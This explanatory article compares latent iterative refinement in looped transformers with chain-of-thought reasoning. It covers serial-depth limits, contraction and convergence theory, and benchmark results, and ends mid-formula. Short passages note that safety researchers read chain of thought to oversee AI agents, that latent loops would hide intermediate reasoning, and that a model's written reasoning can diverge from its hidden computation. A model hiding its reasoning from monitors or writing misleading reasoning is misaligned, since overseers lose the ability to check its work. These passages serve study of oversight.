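# Theoretical limits on latent iterative refinement compared with token-level reasoning

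## Two ways to give a model more computation before it answers

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some questions need more computation than the model can do between reading the prompt and producing its next token. The model can get more computation in two broad ways. In chain of thought (CoT), it writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. In latent iterative refinement, it runs the same layers repeatedly on its internal state without writing anything in between.

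Leading reasoning models rely mainly on CoT. The alternative, looped layers (also called recurrent depth), drew wide attention in September 2026, when Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with them. Several safety researchers objected because reading a model's CoT is one way companies check what their AI agents are doing. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed legible. How much a model could do without producing text is partly a mathematical question, and answering it starts with what a transformer, the network design behind these models, does in a single run.

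### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers, where d is a fixed length called the model's width. Each position in the text now has one such list, called its hidden vector, and these vectors pass through L layers. In each layer, attention brings information into a position from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

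Attention works by matching. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from every hidden vector. It scores a position's query against the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a language model a mask blocks all later positions, so a token draws only on itself and on what came before it. If h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, the whole stack reduces to one rule, here adapted from Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*:

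h(i, l) = Layerₗ( h(0, l−1), h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) )

From the top vector at the last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then picks one.

Because of the mask, no vector depends on later tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore never change, and the model can store them in a key-value cache. For each new token, the model then computes only one new column instead of reprocessing the entire text.

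Under the rule above, a transformer can do a lot of computation in parallel but little in series. A vector at layer l depends only on vectors from layer l−1, so the hardware can work on every position in a layer at the same time. Serial computation, in which each step depends on the result of the step before, is limited because any route from an embedding to the prediction passes through only L layers. A longer prompt adds columns but no layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts individual additions and multiplications instead of layers. Even then, the number of serial steps depends on the text length T only through log T, because adding up T numbers takes about log₂ T rounds of pairwise sums.

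The cache does not raise the limit on dependent steps, because the computation for a token at layer l uses earlier tokens' outputs from layer l−1, and no cached result is fed back into layer 1. A single pass cannot solve a problem if every way of solving it takes more dependent steps than L layers can provide.

### Three update rules

CoT gets round the cap by sending a result back down as text. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, write the rule as

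text(k+1) = text(k) · TF( text(k) )

where TF is a full forward pass ending in one new token and the dot means appending it. The new token enters at the bottom as an embedding, and the stack starts again with that result in hand. After T written tokens the longest dependent chain is roughly T × L layers.

In chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, a written token carries far less information than a hidden vector. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 15 bits for a token and about 41,000 for a hidden vector of 2,560 numbers. This comparison is a little unfair to CoT, because the keys and values computed from the vectors that produced each token stay in the cache, and later tokens can use them at the higher layers. Only the information returned to the bottom layer is limited to about 15 bits per token.

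A looped transformer feeds back the hidden vectors themselves. Writing H for the vectors at all positions and B for a block of layers whose weights stay the same each time, the rule is

H(k+1) = B( H(k) )

A block of k layers run r times has as many parameters as a k-layer model, but the depth and computation of a model with k × r layers. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained small models to add 32 three-digit numbers. A single layer scored 0.0%, one layer looped 12 times scored 99.6%, and 12 separate layers scored 100%, so almost all of the improvement on this task came from depth rather than extra parameters.

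Larger looped models come in two main families. In Ouro and its relatives the whole stack is the loop, and it starts from the token embeddings. The other family follows Huginn, the model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has a prelude P that runs once and encodes the prompt, a recurrent block R, and a coda C that runs once and decodes the result:

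E = P(x), S(k+1) = R( E, S(k) ), output = C( S(r) )

The starting state S(0) is random noise. Huginn has eight distinct layers: two in the prelude, four in the loop and two in the coda. Running the loop 32 times gives an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The E inside R means that every loop receives the encoded prompt again, which is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues explain this choice by comparison with gradient descent, which finds a minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step needs the data as well as the current guess. If the procedure received the data only at the start, nothing would tie its later steps to the particular problem. Injection also means that the hidden vectors don't have to store the whole question while they serve as workspace.

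In practice, the benefit of injection is uneven. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained 730-million-parameter models with and without it. In the Huginn-style layout, injection raised scores by 6.6 points on BBH-CoT, a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, and by 5.5 on the coding test HumanEval+, but lowered them by 3.6 on the mathematics test MATH500. The last two differences amount to nine and 18 problems, so the pattern across tasks deserves more weight than any one figure. In *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026), no form of injection changed average accuracy by more than about half a point, which is within the variation between training runs.

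Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, lies somewhere between the other two. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. The sequence grows by one position per step, as in CoT, but the model samples no token. The top hidden vector becomes the next input:

input(t+1) = h(t, L)

Special markers switch this latent mode on and off, and the cache stores every "continuous thought" for later positions to use. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to do this in stages. They started with ordinary written reasoning, then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text. Training is slow because n thoughts require n + 1 sequential passes.

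### Over depth or across positions

A looped transformer and Coconut both reason without writing out intermediate tokens, but the looped transformer recurs over layers and Coconut over sequence positions, so their depth is limited for different reasons.

Looping is recurrence over depth. The chain of sequential computation before each token is k × r layers long, plus any prelude and coda, and its length is the same for every token. The model then picks a token, and only that token is fed back to the first layer. This holds as long as each loop reads cached entries only from the same loop or an earlier one. If the first loop could read the final states of earlier tokens, the separate chains for those tokens would join into one long chain.

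Coconut carries its state across positions, and so does TurboConn, an architecture that Tang and Lu propose. TurboConn sends vectors from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, while the model still generates ordinary text. If the top layer connects to the bottom layer, a model with L layers has a chain of sequential computation n × L layers long over n tokens, and this chain doesn't pass through the generated text.

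| Method | What goes back, and where | Longest chain of layers with no text in between |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | One token, to the bottom of the stack | L |
| Looped transformer, r loops of k layers | All hidden vectors, to the start of the block | about k × r |
| Coconut, c continuous thoughts | The last hidden vector, as the next input | (c + 1) × L |
| TurboConn, n positions | Higher-layer vectors, to lower layers at the next position | n × L |

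Looping still handles all positions in parallel, but Tang and Lu point out that making a model D times deeper this way takes about D times the computing time and memory for every token, easy or hard. TurboConn adds almost no time or memory to text generation, but it slows training and prompt processing because the model must go through the tokens in order. Processing tokens in groups of g recovers some of the speed but divides the depth by g.

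### Five shuffles of three cups

Someone puts cups A, B and C in a row and makes five swaps in this order: the first two places, the last two, the outer two, the first two, and the last two. What is the final order of the cups?

With CoT, the model writes BAC, BCA, ACB, CAB and CBA, working out each entry from the previous one and a single shuffle. A running record like this helped GPT-3 track a ball under three cups in *Statler* (2023), a study of language models for robot planning. GPT-3 did best when prompted to write down the state right after each swap, and the advantage over the other prompts grew with the number of swaps.

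A looped model could also handle one shuffle per loop and finish in five loops. But it has a vector for every shuffle at once, so it can work faster by merging shuffles in parallel. In the first loop, position 2 merges shuffles 1 and 2 into a single move, while position 4 does the same with shuffles 3 and 4. Each merged move shifts every cup one place to the left and sends the first cup to the end. In the second loop, position 4 combines these two moves, which turns ABC into CAB. In the third loop, position 5 adds the last swap, which gives CBA. This takes three loops instead of five written steps, and 1,000 shuffles would take ten loops instead of 1,000 written steps.

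Xu and Sato generalise this to problems that are graphs of small computations. CoT can work through such a graph node by node, while a loop with enough width can compute all the nodes at one level together. The shortcut for the cups exists because shuffles can be grouped in any way without changing the result, which not every problem allows. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that ordinary transformers trained to compose permutations learn to merge them in a tree, sometimes after first working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Those models used separate layers, not loops.

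After CoT, the context holds five orderings in plain text, along with their cached keys and values, and the model can return to any of them. The loop adds no text and overwrites its vectors on each pass. After the second loop, the merged move for shuffles 3 and 4 is lost unless the block has copied it elsewhere in the same fixed-width vectors. Input injection restores the shuffles but not the partial results. A person can find the first mistake in the CoT by comparing each ordering with its shuffle, but the loop shows them only the question and the answer, "CBA".

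A loop takes more computation than a written step. A written step processes one new position and reads the rest from the cache, whereas a loop, as Xu and Sato define it, recomputes every position. They still count one loop as one written step, on the grounds that the two take a similar amount of time, because reading from the cache leaves much of the hardware idle and a loop uses that idle hardware.

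### What a model can represent, what training finds, what an observer sees

The claim that a loop can solve a problem may be only about expressivity, meaning that some setting of the weights would solve it. Saunshi and colleagues' result that T loops can simulate T steps of CoT is a claim of this kind. It doesn't establish whether training would find those weights.

Training often fails to find suitable weights even when they exist. Tang and Lu fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model to say whether a string of up to 70 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It scored 53.78%, little better than chance, and reached 100% once they added the TurboConn connections. They take this as evidence that a lack of depth holds models back. But merging the digits in pairs takes only seven rounds, and the model has several times that many layers, so quite possibly suitable weights existed in the plain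 model too and training failed to find them. Supervision also matters. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to track permutations only when the training text revealed the state at every step.

Readable reasoning text may leave out what drove the answer. Hao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can write one line of reasoning while its hidden computation follows another. Hidden vectors can be partly inspected, for example by applying the output layer to a continuous thought and seeing which words score highest. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which follows the hidden states of eight looped models loop by loop, describes what happens inside such models as largely unexplored.

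The word "looped" also doesn't indicate how much reasoning is hidden, since it applies to a model with two loops as well as one with 200. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The paper's standard for a readable step excludes Coconut's continuous thoughts but includes ordinary CoT, even when training has made it hard to follow.

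### History of the looped idea

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced the looped transformer in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Earlier recurrent networks stepped through a text word by word, whereas the Universal Transformer repeatedly revised the vectors at all positions together, using the same weights each time. It could stop early at positions that needed less work. On a set of simple reading puzzles, it averaged 2.3 revisions per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three, though with a wide spread. Bai, Kolter and Koltun studied unlimited repetition in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019). In the networks they studied, the state tended to settle at a fixed point, which another application of the layer leaves unchanged. They therefore replaced the loop with a root-finding method that solves for that point directly, which cut memory use in training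 by up to 88%. They also described "diminishing returns" as the state approached the fixed point, with each further layer changing it less than the one before.

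## What it means for a repeated update to converge

If every loop removes the same share of the remaining distance to a fixed point, each loop moves the state less than the one before. This is the simplest mathematical model of the diminishing returns that Bai, Kolter and Koltun described, and it is based on a theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922.

### Banach's theorem and the number of loops

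Write G for one loop with the prompt held fixed, so that h(t+1) = G(h(t)), where h stands for the hidden vectors at all positions together. G is a contraction if there is a number L below 1, the contraction factor, for which

‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all states a and b

The double bars denote a norm, which is a measure of a vector's size such as its ordinary length. In words, a loop shrinks the distance between any two states to at most L times what it was. Under this condition G has exactly one fixed point h*, and the loop approaches it from every starting state. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, give the theorem together with its rate:

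‖h(T) − h*‖ ≤ L^T · ‖h(0) − h*‖

Since G leaves h* unchanged, the distance ‖h(T) − h*‖ equals ‖G(h(T−1)) − G(h*)‖, which is at most L · ‖h(T−1) − h*‖. Applying this inequality T times gives the bound ‖h(T) − h*‖ ≤ L^T · ‖h(0) − h*‖.

G cannot have two fixed points, because applying G would leave the distance between them unchanged, whereas G shrinks the distance between any two different points. A fixed point must exist because the changes from loop to loop shrink at least as fast as 1, L, L², and so on. These changes add up to a finite total, so the state converges to some point, and G maps that point to itself.

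To cut the starting distance to a fraction ε, it is enough that L^T ≤ ε. Taking logarithms gives

T ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/L)

For a tolerance of 2%, ln(1/ε) is 3.91, so the update needs 6 loops at L = 0.5, 38 at L = 0.9 and 390 at L = 0.99. Tightening the tolerance to 1% adds only 1, 6 and 69 loops, respectively. At L = 0.9, the first loop lowers the bound by 10 percentage points, and the 22nd lowers it by about one.

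Nobody knows h* in advance, so researchers usually measure how much the state changes per loop. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), for example, counts a token in Huginn as converged once its relative change stays below 2%. The state can still be more than 2% away from the fixed point, because by the triangle inequality the remaining distance can be as large as the last change divided by 1 − L. This is twice the change at L = 0.5 but 100 times the change at L = 0.99, so a state that moves by 2% of its length per loop could still be twice its length away from the fixed point.

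### Loops that settle without a guarantee, and loops that don't settle

Contraction is a strong condition because it must hold for every pair of states, including states the model never visits. Loops that update a single number are enough to show what can happen without contraction.

| Update | What happens |
|---|---|
| h ← 0.5h + 1 | Global contraction: every start leads to 2 |
| h ← h² | Local contraction: starts between −1 and 1 lead to 0, while starts beyond them grow without limit |
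| h ← tanh(2h) | Two attractors: positive starts lead to 0.96 and negative starts to −0.96 |
| h ← −tanh(2h) | Cycle: every start except 0 ends up alternating between 0.96 and −0.96 |
| h ← 4h(1 − h) | Wandering: almost every start between 0 and 1 keeps moving within that range and never repeats |

All five updates have a fixed point, so the existence of one proves little. By Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a solid ball into itself has a fixed point, but repeating the map need not lead there. ("Cyclic fixed points", a term in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), are not cycles in the table's sense. The state is the same after every full loop and moves only between the layers inside it.)

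Near a fixed point, the slope of the update determines how a small error changes. A slope of 0.5 halves the error on each loop, while a slope of −2 doubles it and flips its sign. For a state made of many numbers, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, J, and a small error δ becomes roughly Jδ after one loop. The spectral radius of J is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, all sufficiently small errors eventually shrink to zero, and in the long run each loop multiplies the slowest-shrinking errors by about the spectral radius.

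Designers can sometimes stabilize a loop by damping it, which means moving only a fraction β of the way to the new state. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) shows that damping changes an eigenvalue λ to 1 − β + βλ. With β = 0.5, the slope of −2 that causes the cycle in the table becomes −0.5, and the damped loop settles at 0 from any start. A slope of +2 only drops to 1.5, so damping can stop an oscillation but not an error that grows steadily in one direction.

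How much the contraction condition misses is clear from a small experiment by Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*. The update was

h ← 0.368h + tanh(g · Wh + e)

where W is a random 8 × 8 matrix, e is the input and the gain g sets the strength of the nonlinear part. W can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 5.39, and the slope of tanh is never more than 1. One loop therefore multiplies the distance between two states by at most 0.368 + 5.39g, which is below 1 only when g is below 0.117. In the experiment the loop still settled at gains up to 0.25, and it wandered without settling from 0.30. The bound is too cautious because it assumes that tanh always has its steepest slope, whereas at the fixed point the slope was lower.

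### Errors that grow before they shrink

A spectral radius below 1 is a weaker condition than local contraction. Local contraction means that each loop shrinks every small error, while the spectral radius describes only the long run. Buehlmaier illustrates the difference with the matrix

J = [ 0.9  5 ; 0  0.9 ]

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but an error of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to 5.1 after one loop and 9.0 after two. It peaks at about 19.4 around loops 9 and 10, and doesn't fall below its starting size until loop 55. Reaching 2% of the starting error takes 97 loops, compared with the 38 that would suffice with a contraction factor of 0.9. The error grows at first because each loop adds some of the second coordinate's error to the first coordinate, and for a while this adds more than the decay removes.

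Errors can grow before shrinking only if J is non-normal, meaning that JJᵀ differs from JᵀJ. For a normal matrix, the largest one-step amplification (the operator norm) equals the spectral radius, so errors shrink from the first step if the spectral radius is below 1. Non-normal growth is common. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) gives a one-parameter example of gradient descent with momentum in which the spectral radius is below 1, but amplification peaks at 5.1 and stays above 1 for about 30 steps. Temporary growth can also be useful, and *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (2019) builds it into a network to help it learn long-range dependencies.

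Buehlmaier also measured a full transformer block with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward network, using 16 positions and a width of 32. Each loop kept a fixed fraction of the old state, called the carry, and added the block's output. At each of five carries from 0.3 to 0.95, one or two of ten sets of random weights failed to settle within 20,000 loops, although the design kept their states bounded and ensured that a fixed point existed.

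Every loop that settled had a spectral radius below 1 and an operator norm above 1, so a check for contraction in the ordinary norm would have failed all of them. The operator norm averaged 1.88 at a carry of 0.3 and 1.07 at 0.9. The average spectral radius rose from 0.84 at the lowest carry to 0.99 at the highest, so convergence could be very slow. With a carry of 0.5 in all 32 channels, the state settled in 168 loops, but raising the carry of just one channel to 0.99 increased that to 1,535.

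Larger blocks settled less reliably. At a carry of 0.9, with 100 sets of weights per width, 17% failed to settle at width 32 and 29% at width 256. The average settling time rose from about 1,200 loops to 4,800, under a strict standard that required the change per loop to fall below a billionth of the state's size. These results show that a bounded loop with normalisation doesn't have to converge, but they don't predict how a trained language model behaves, because the weights were random and the blocks tiny.

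Buehlmaier's analysis also shows that in a causal transformer, where no position can draw on later ones, the Jacobian's eigenvalues don't measure how positions affect one another. If the Jacobian's rows and columns follow the order of the text, everything above its diagonal blocks is zero. Its eigenvalues are then those of the diagonal blocks, which describe how each position affects itself. Attention between different positions can raise the operator norm, but at a given state it has no effect on the spectral radius. If a loop's main job is to pass information along the text, its spectral radius may therefore be almost useless for predicting how long that takes.

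### A loop that adds up a list

Suppose a loop has to compute the running sums of n numbers. Position i holds a guess s_i, and every position updates at once from the previous guess of its left neighbour:

s_i ← s_(i−1) + x_i, with s_0 = 0

For the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and initial guesses of zero, the loop produces:

| Loop | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
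| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

The correct sums form the only fixed point. The Jacobian has 1s just below the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, so its eigenvalues and spectral radius are all 0. Each loop moves every error one place to the right without shrinking it, and removes any error in the last position. An error in the first position therefore lasts for n − 1 loops and disappears at loop n, so the last sum is in general right only after n loops. The spectral radius alone does not reveal this delay, because its value of 0 is the lowest possible and corresponds to the fastest convergence.

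Numerical analysts call this update Jacobi iteration. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) proves that it reproduces any step-by-step recurrence of length n exactly, from any initial guess, in at most n parallel rounds. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, calls long-run convergence rates "subtle" in this setting because the iteration reaches the exact solution after a finite number of rounds. The iteration therefore ends before reaching the long-run behavior that a spectral radius describes.

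The same loop shows why a contraction factor means little without its norm. The running-sum loop isn't a contraction in the ordinary norm. But it is a contraction with L = 0.5 in a norm that multiplies the error at each position i by (1/2)^i and takes the largest result, because each loop moves every error to a position with half the weight. For 20 numbers, the bound then puts the error after ten loops at no more than 0.1% of its starting size in this norm. The last entry may still be badly wrong, because its error is multiplied by less than a millionth. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any update that converges to a single fixed point from every start is a contraction in some metric, and that the metric can be chosen to give any factor between 0 and 1.

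Now suppose the inputs are random bits and the task is to determine whether their sum is odd or even. If the state starts at zero, the last entry after T loops is the sum of only the last T bits. The sum of the remaining bits is equally likely to be odd or even, so an answer based on that entry is right half the time. With 20 bits, accuracy stays at 50% through loop 19 and jumps to 100% at loop 20.

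If the score is instead the squared error of the sum, the same states give a different curve. For independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, each loop lowers the expected squared error by the same amount. If the numbers get much smaller towards the start of the list, the first few loops bring most of the gain. So whether gains come early, late or evenly depends on the question and on how the model reads its answer from the state, as well as on how the state converges.

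A different update can solve the same problem in fewer than 20 loops. Merging the bits in pairs, as in the cup example, takes five, but an answer read from the last position after any of the first four loops would still be no better than chance.

### Fixed points with wrong answers

The fixed point of the running-sum loop is the right answer, but a trained loop is not guaranteed to reach it. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network trained on very hard Sudoku puzzles. On some puzzles the state wandered or oscillated, and on others it settled at a fixed point that gave a wrong grid. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls these wrong fixed points "spurious fixed points". On one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped both a correct attractor and a false one. Starting states nearer the correct attractor reached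 the solution in one or two loops, while those nearer the false one stayed stuck for many loops or permanently.

Much of the model's error seems to have come from the path its state happened to take. Relabeling the digits of a Sudoku gives the network a different input but leaves the puzzle's logic unchanged. Taking a majority vote over nine such versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%.

Forcing the loop to have a single fixed point removes false attractors, but it can remove the solution too. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) built a looped puzzle solver that moves its state a fraction λ of the way towards the encoded input before each loop. They proved that if λ is close enough to 1, the loop has one fixed point and reaches it from almost any start. They also varied λ in a trained Sudoku model whose own value was 0.47. Above 0.8, eight different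 starts led to the same state on each of the 32 test puzzles, but that state no longer gave the solution. They didn't retrain the model at the higher values, which might have helped. But retraining could help only to a limited extent, because when λ is near 1 each loop erases almost everything the previous one computed, so the result is close to that of a single pass.

Training can also produce a model whose state passes through the right answer without settling there. Buehlmaier trained a model with eight loops to copy a symbol across a gap of six positions, when attention could reach back only one position per loop. Accuracy was 100% at loop 8, 89% at loop 9 and 42% at loop 10, and it was at chance from loop 12. Yet training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. The model had learned to have the answer ready at loop 8, but training did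 not reward it for keeping the answer after that. When he varied the number of loops between 7 and 16 during training, accuracy held up across that range but not beyond it.

A state can also keep moving long after the answer is final. On mazes, the accuracy of Zela and colleagues' model levelled off within 20 to 35 loops, but their convergence test stopped the loop only after 108 on average. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) traces part of such delays to slow oscillations in the state. Once the state has stopped moving, later loops contain no information about how it got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) trained 64 looped transformers to perfect accuracy on inputs like those in training. Their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100%, but measurements taken in the late loops didn't distinguish the models that did well from those that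 did badly.

Averages can also hide when gains happen. Across Ren and Liu's test puzzles, the average error fell smoothly from loop to loop, much as it would if the model were steadily approaching a fixed point. But on individual puzzles, the error typically dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many loops, and then either fell to zero almost at once or never reached it. A smooth average curve may therefore reflect many puzzles that the model solves suddenly at different loops.

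## How much language models gain from extra loops

Researchers have measured the effect of extra loops in language models in three ways. They run a trained model for more loops when it answers, train separate models with different numbers of loops, or fix the amount of computation and compare adding loops with adding parameters. The graphs look similar, but a flat curve means something different in each case.

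### Running a finished model for longer

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and trained on about 800 billion tokens. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32, so the finished model can answer after any number of loops. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it solves none of the problems after one loop and 34.8% after 32 loops under strict marking. It writes out its working in both cases, so its score doesn't come from the loops alone. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) suppressed the written steps and found that extra loops could not make up for them.

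On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, Huginn scored 23.3% after four loops, 24.9% after eight, 29.2% after 16 and 31.4% after 32. Some of its other published scores are harder to compare across loop counts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, the paper's results table shows a jump from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, but a graph in the same paper shows the score already close to its peak at eight. This is probably because the table adjusts scores for answer length only in its 32-loop row. The MMLU scores are not adjusted for length.

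Ouro's curve is shorter and steeper. Its two models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, with the prediction scored after every loop. The "Thinking" versions were trained further on long written solutions. OlympiadBench is a set of competition problems in mathematics and science.

| Test loops | 1.4B, MMLU (%) | 2.6B, MMLU (%) | 1.4B-Thinking, OlympiadBench (%) | 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench (%) |
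|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 73.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 39.3 |

On MMLU, the smaller Ouro model gains 19 points from the second loop, six from the third and less than one from the fourth, and its score then falls slowly with further loops. The larger Thinking model loses almost half its OlympiadBench score between loops 4 and 8. Ouro had some training with those later loops, because its developers used eight for the first 3 trillion tokens before spikes in the loss led them to cut the number to four.

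*SanSi* (2026), a looped decision model trained with eight loops, declines more gently, from 72.0% accuracy at loop 8 to 70.1% at loop 16. Over those eight extra loops, it changed 10.8% of its answers, with 5.1% going from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that naively repeating layers in a model trained without loops usually makes it worse.

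Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, fitted a formula to the test-time curve. They trained models of 140 million and 370 million parameters with averages of two to 12 loops and ran each for up to 24. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The best fit was

loss(T) = floor + Z · e^(−zT)

where T is the number of test loops and the floor, Z and z are fitted constants. Each loop removes the same share of the remaining gap, as in Banach's bound. But the gap here is in loss, not in distance between states, and Prairie and colleagues call the connection to stable dynamics "purely speculative".

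Prairie and colleagues fitted a saturating curve to the losses. A power law with no floor fitted more than 40 times worse. They didn't try a logarithmic curve, but the losses cover such a narrow range that it would be almost the same as the saturating one.

The lowest loss a model could reach by adding test loops was very close to its loss at the average number of training loops, so running it beyond that number brought almost no improvement. Training with more loops also slowed the approach to that lowest loss. A model trained with 12 loops needs about twice as many test loops as one trained with six to close the same share of the gap.

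A steep drop in loss over the first few loops at test time is weak evidence of how much looping adds. Prairie and colleagues trained two 140-million-parameter looped models that differed only in whether the number of loops varied within a batch of text or only between batches. The first model's loss fell from 3.38 after one loop to 2.98 after eight, while the second's fell from 8.99 to 2.97. Looping therefore appeared to reduce loss by 0.4 in one model and 6.0 in the other, even though they ended up equally good.

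Huginn has the same problem. At an early checkpoint, it scored 34.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, after one loop and 53.6% after 32. An otherwise identical model that always used a single pass scored 46.4% when trained on the same amount of text. About 12 of the 20 points therefore reflect how poorly a looped model does when it is stopped after one loop.

### Training with more loops

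Training a separate model for each loop count avoids this problem. In *DeepLoop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, training each on 50 billion tokens. They compared plain looping with their own method, which rescales each layer's contribution to the hidden state according to the number of loops.

| Training loops | Small, plain (loss) | Small, DeepLoop (loss) | Medium, plain (loss) | Medium, DeepLoop (loss) |
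|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.863 | 2.863 | 2.625 | 2.626 |
| 3 | 2.808 | 2.792 | 2.578 | 2.563 |
| 5 | 2.791 | 2.768 | 2.564 | 2.544 |
| 7 | 2.770 | 2.751 | 2.556 | 2.528 |

At the medium size, DeepLoop's loss fell by 0.064 from one loop to three, by 0.018 from three to five and by 0.016 from five to seven. The gains shrink, but the loss shows no sign of leveling off by seven loops. Between three and seven loops, each doubling of the loop count lowers the loss by about 0.03 at both sizes, so a logarithmic curve would fit these points reasonably well. However, four points per curve and one training run per point are too few to distinguish it from a curve that levels off later.

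Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, found instead that adding plain loops made their 318-million-parameter model much worse. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, rose from 43.1 with three training loops to 51.4 with six and 3,871.5 with nine. The nine-loop training run failed, so the last figure doesn't measure what nine loops can do. In shorter diagnostic runs, gradients swung widely and hidden vectors grew as the researchers added loops. Their redesigned model, which makes the previous loop's output available to every layer through attention, trained stably with 12 loops.

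The plain models in *DeepLoop* kept improving through seven loops, so the point where plain looping breaks down depends on how the model is built and trained. Several other changes let models run more loops before this happens. *Loop-μP* (2026) divides each layer's contribution by the number of loops and trains stably with up to eight loops. Prairie and colleagues limited how much of the old state each loop could carry over. Their model converged at all five learning rates they tried, while the plain version converged only at the lowest.

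The gains from extra loops flatten even when training is stable. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) found diminishing returns between two and six loops at 136 million and 579 million parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that performance eventually falls at very large loop counts. It falls sharply when attention and the feed-forward network loop separately, and much later when the whole stack or its middle part loops. But *LoopMTP* (2026) added a training objective based on predicting several future tokens, and its perplexity kept improving with more loops.

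Shortcuts in training can also create a plateau. In an early experiment, Prairie and colleagues saved memory by adjusting the weights using only the last four loops. The loss fell from 2.477 with an average of four training loops to 2.453 with eight, but was 2.458 with 32. When they used the last 12 loops instead of the last four in a model with 20 loops, the loss fell from 2.500 to 2.474, about as much as it fell between four loops and eight in the first experiment.

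The best number of loops also rises with the training budget. Prairie and colleagues held the parameter count fixed and divided each budget between loops and text. The best number of loops grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.40, and the best number of tokens as the budget to the power 0.78. With ten times the computation, it is therefore best to use about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as much text. For the 140-million-parameter model, the best average number of loops rose from two at the smallest budget to ten at a budget 64 times larger.

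### Loops against parameters at equal compute

The computation that extra loops use could have paid for a larger model instead. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a price on the difference. They trained models with one, two, four and eight loops, over a roughly 50-fold range of training compute, and fitted

loss = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

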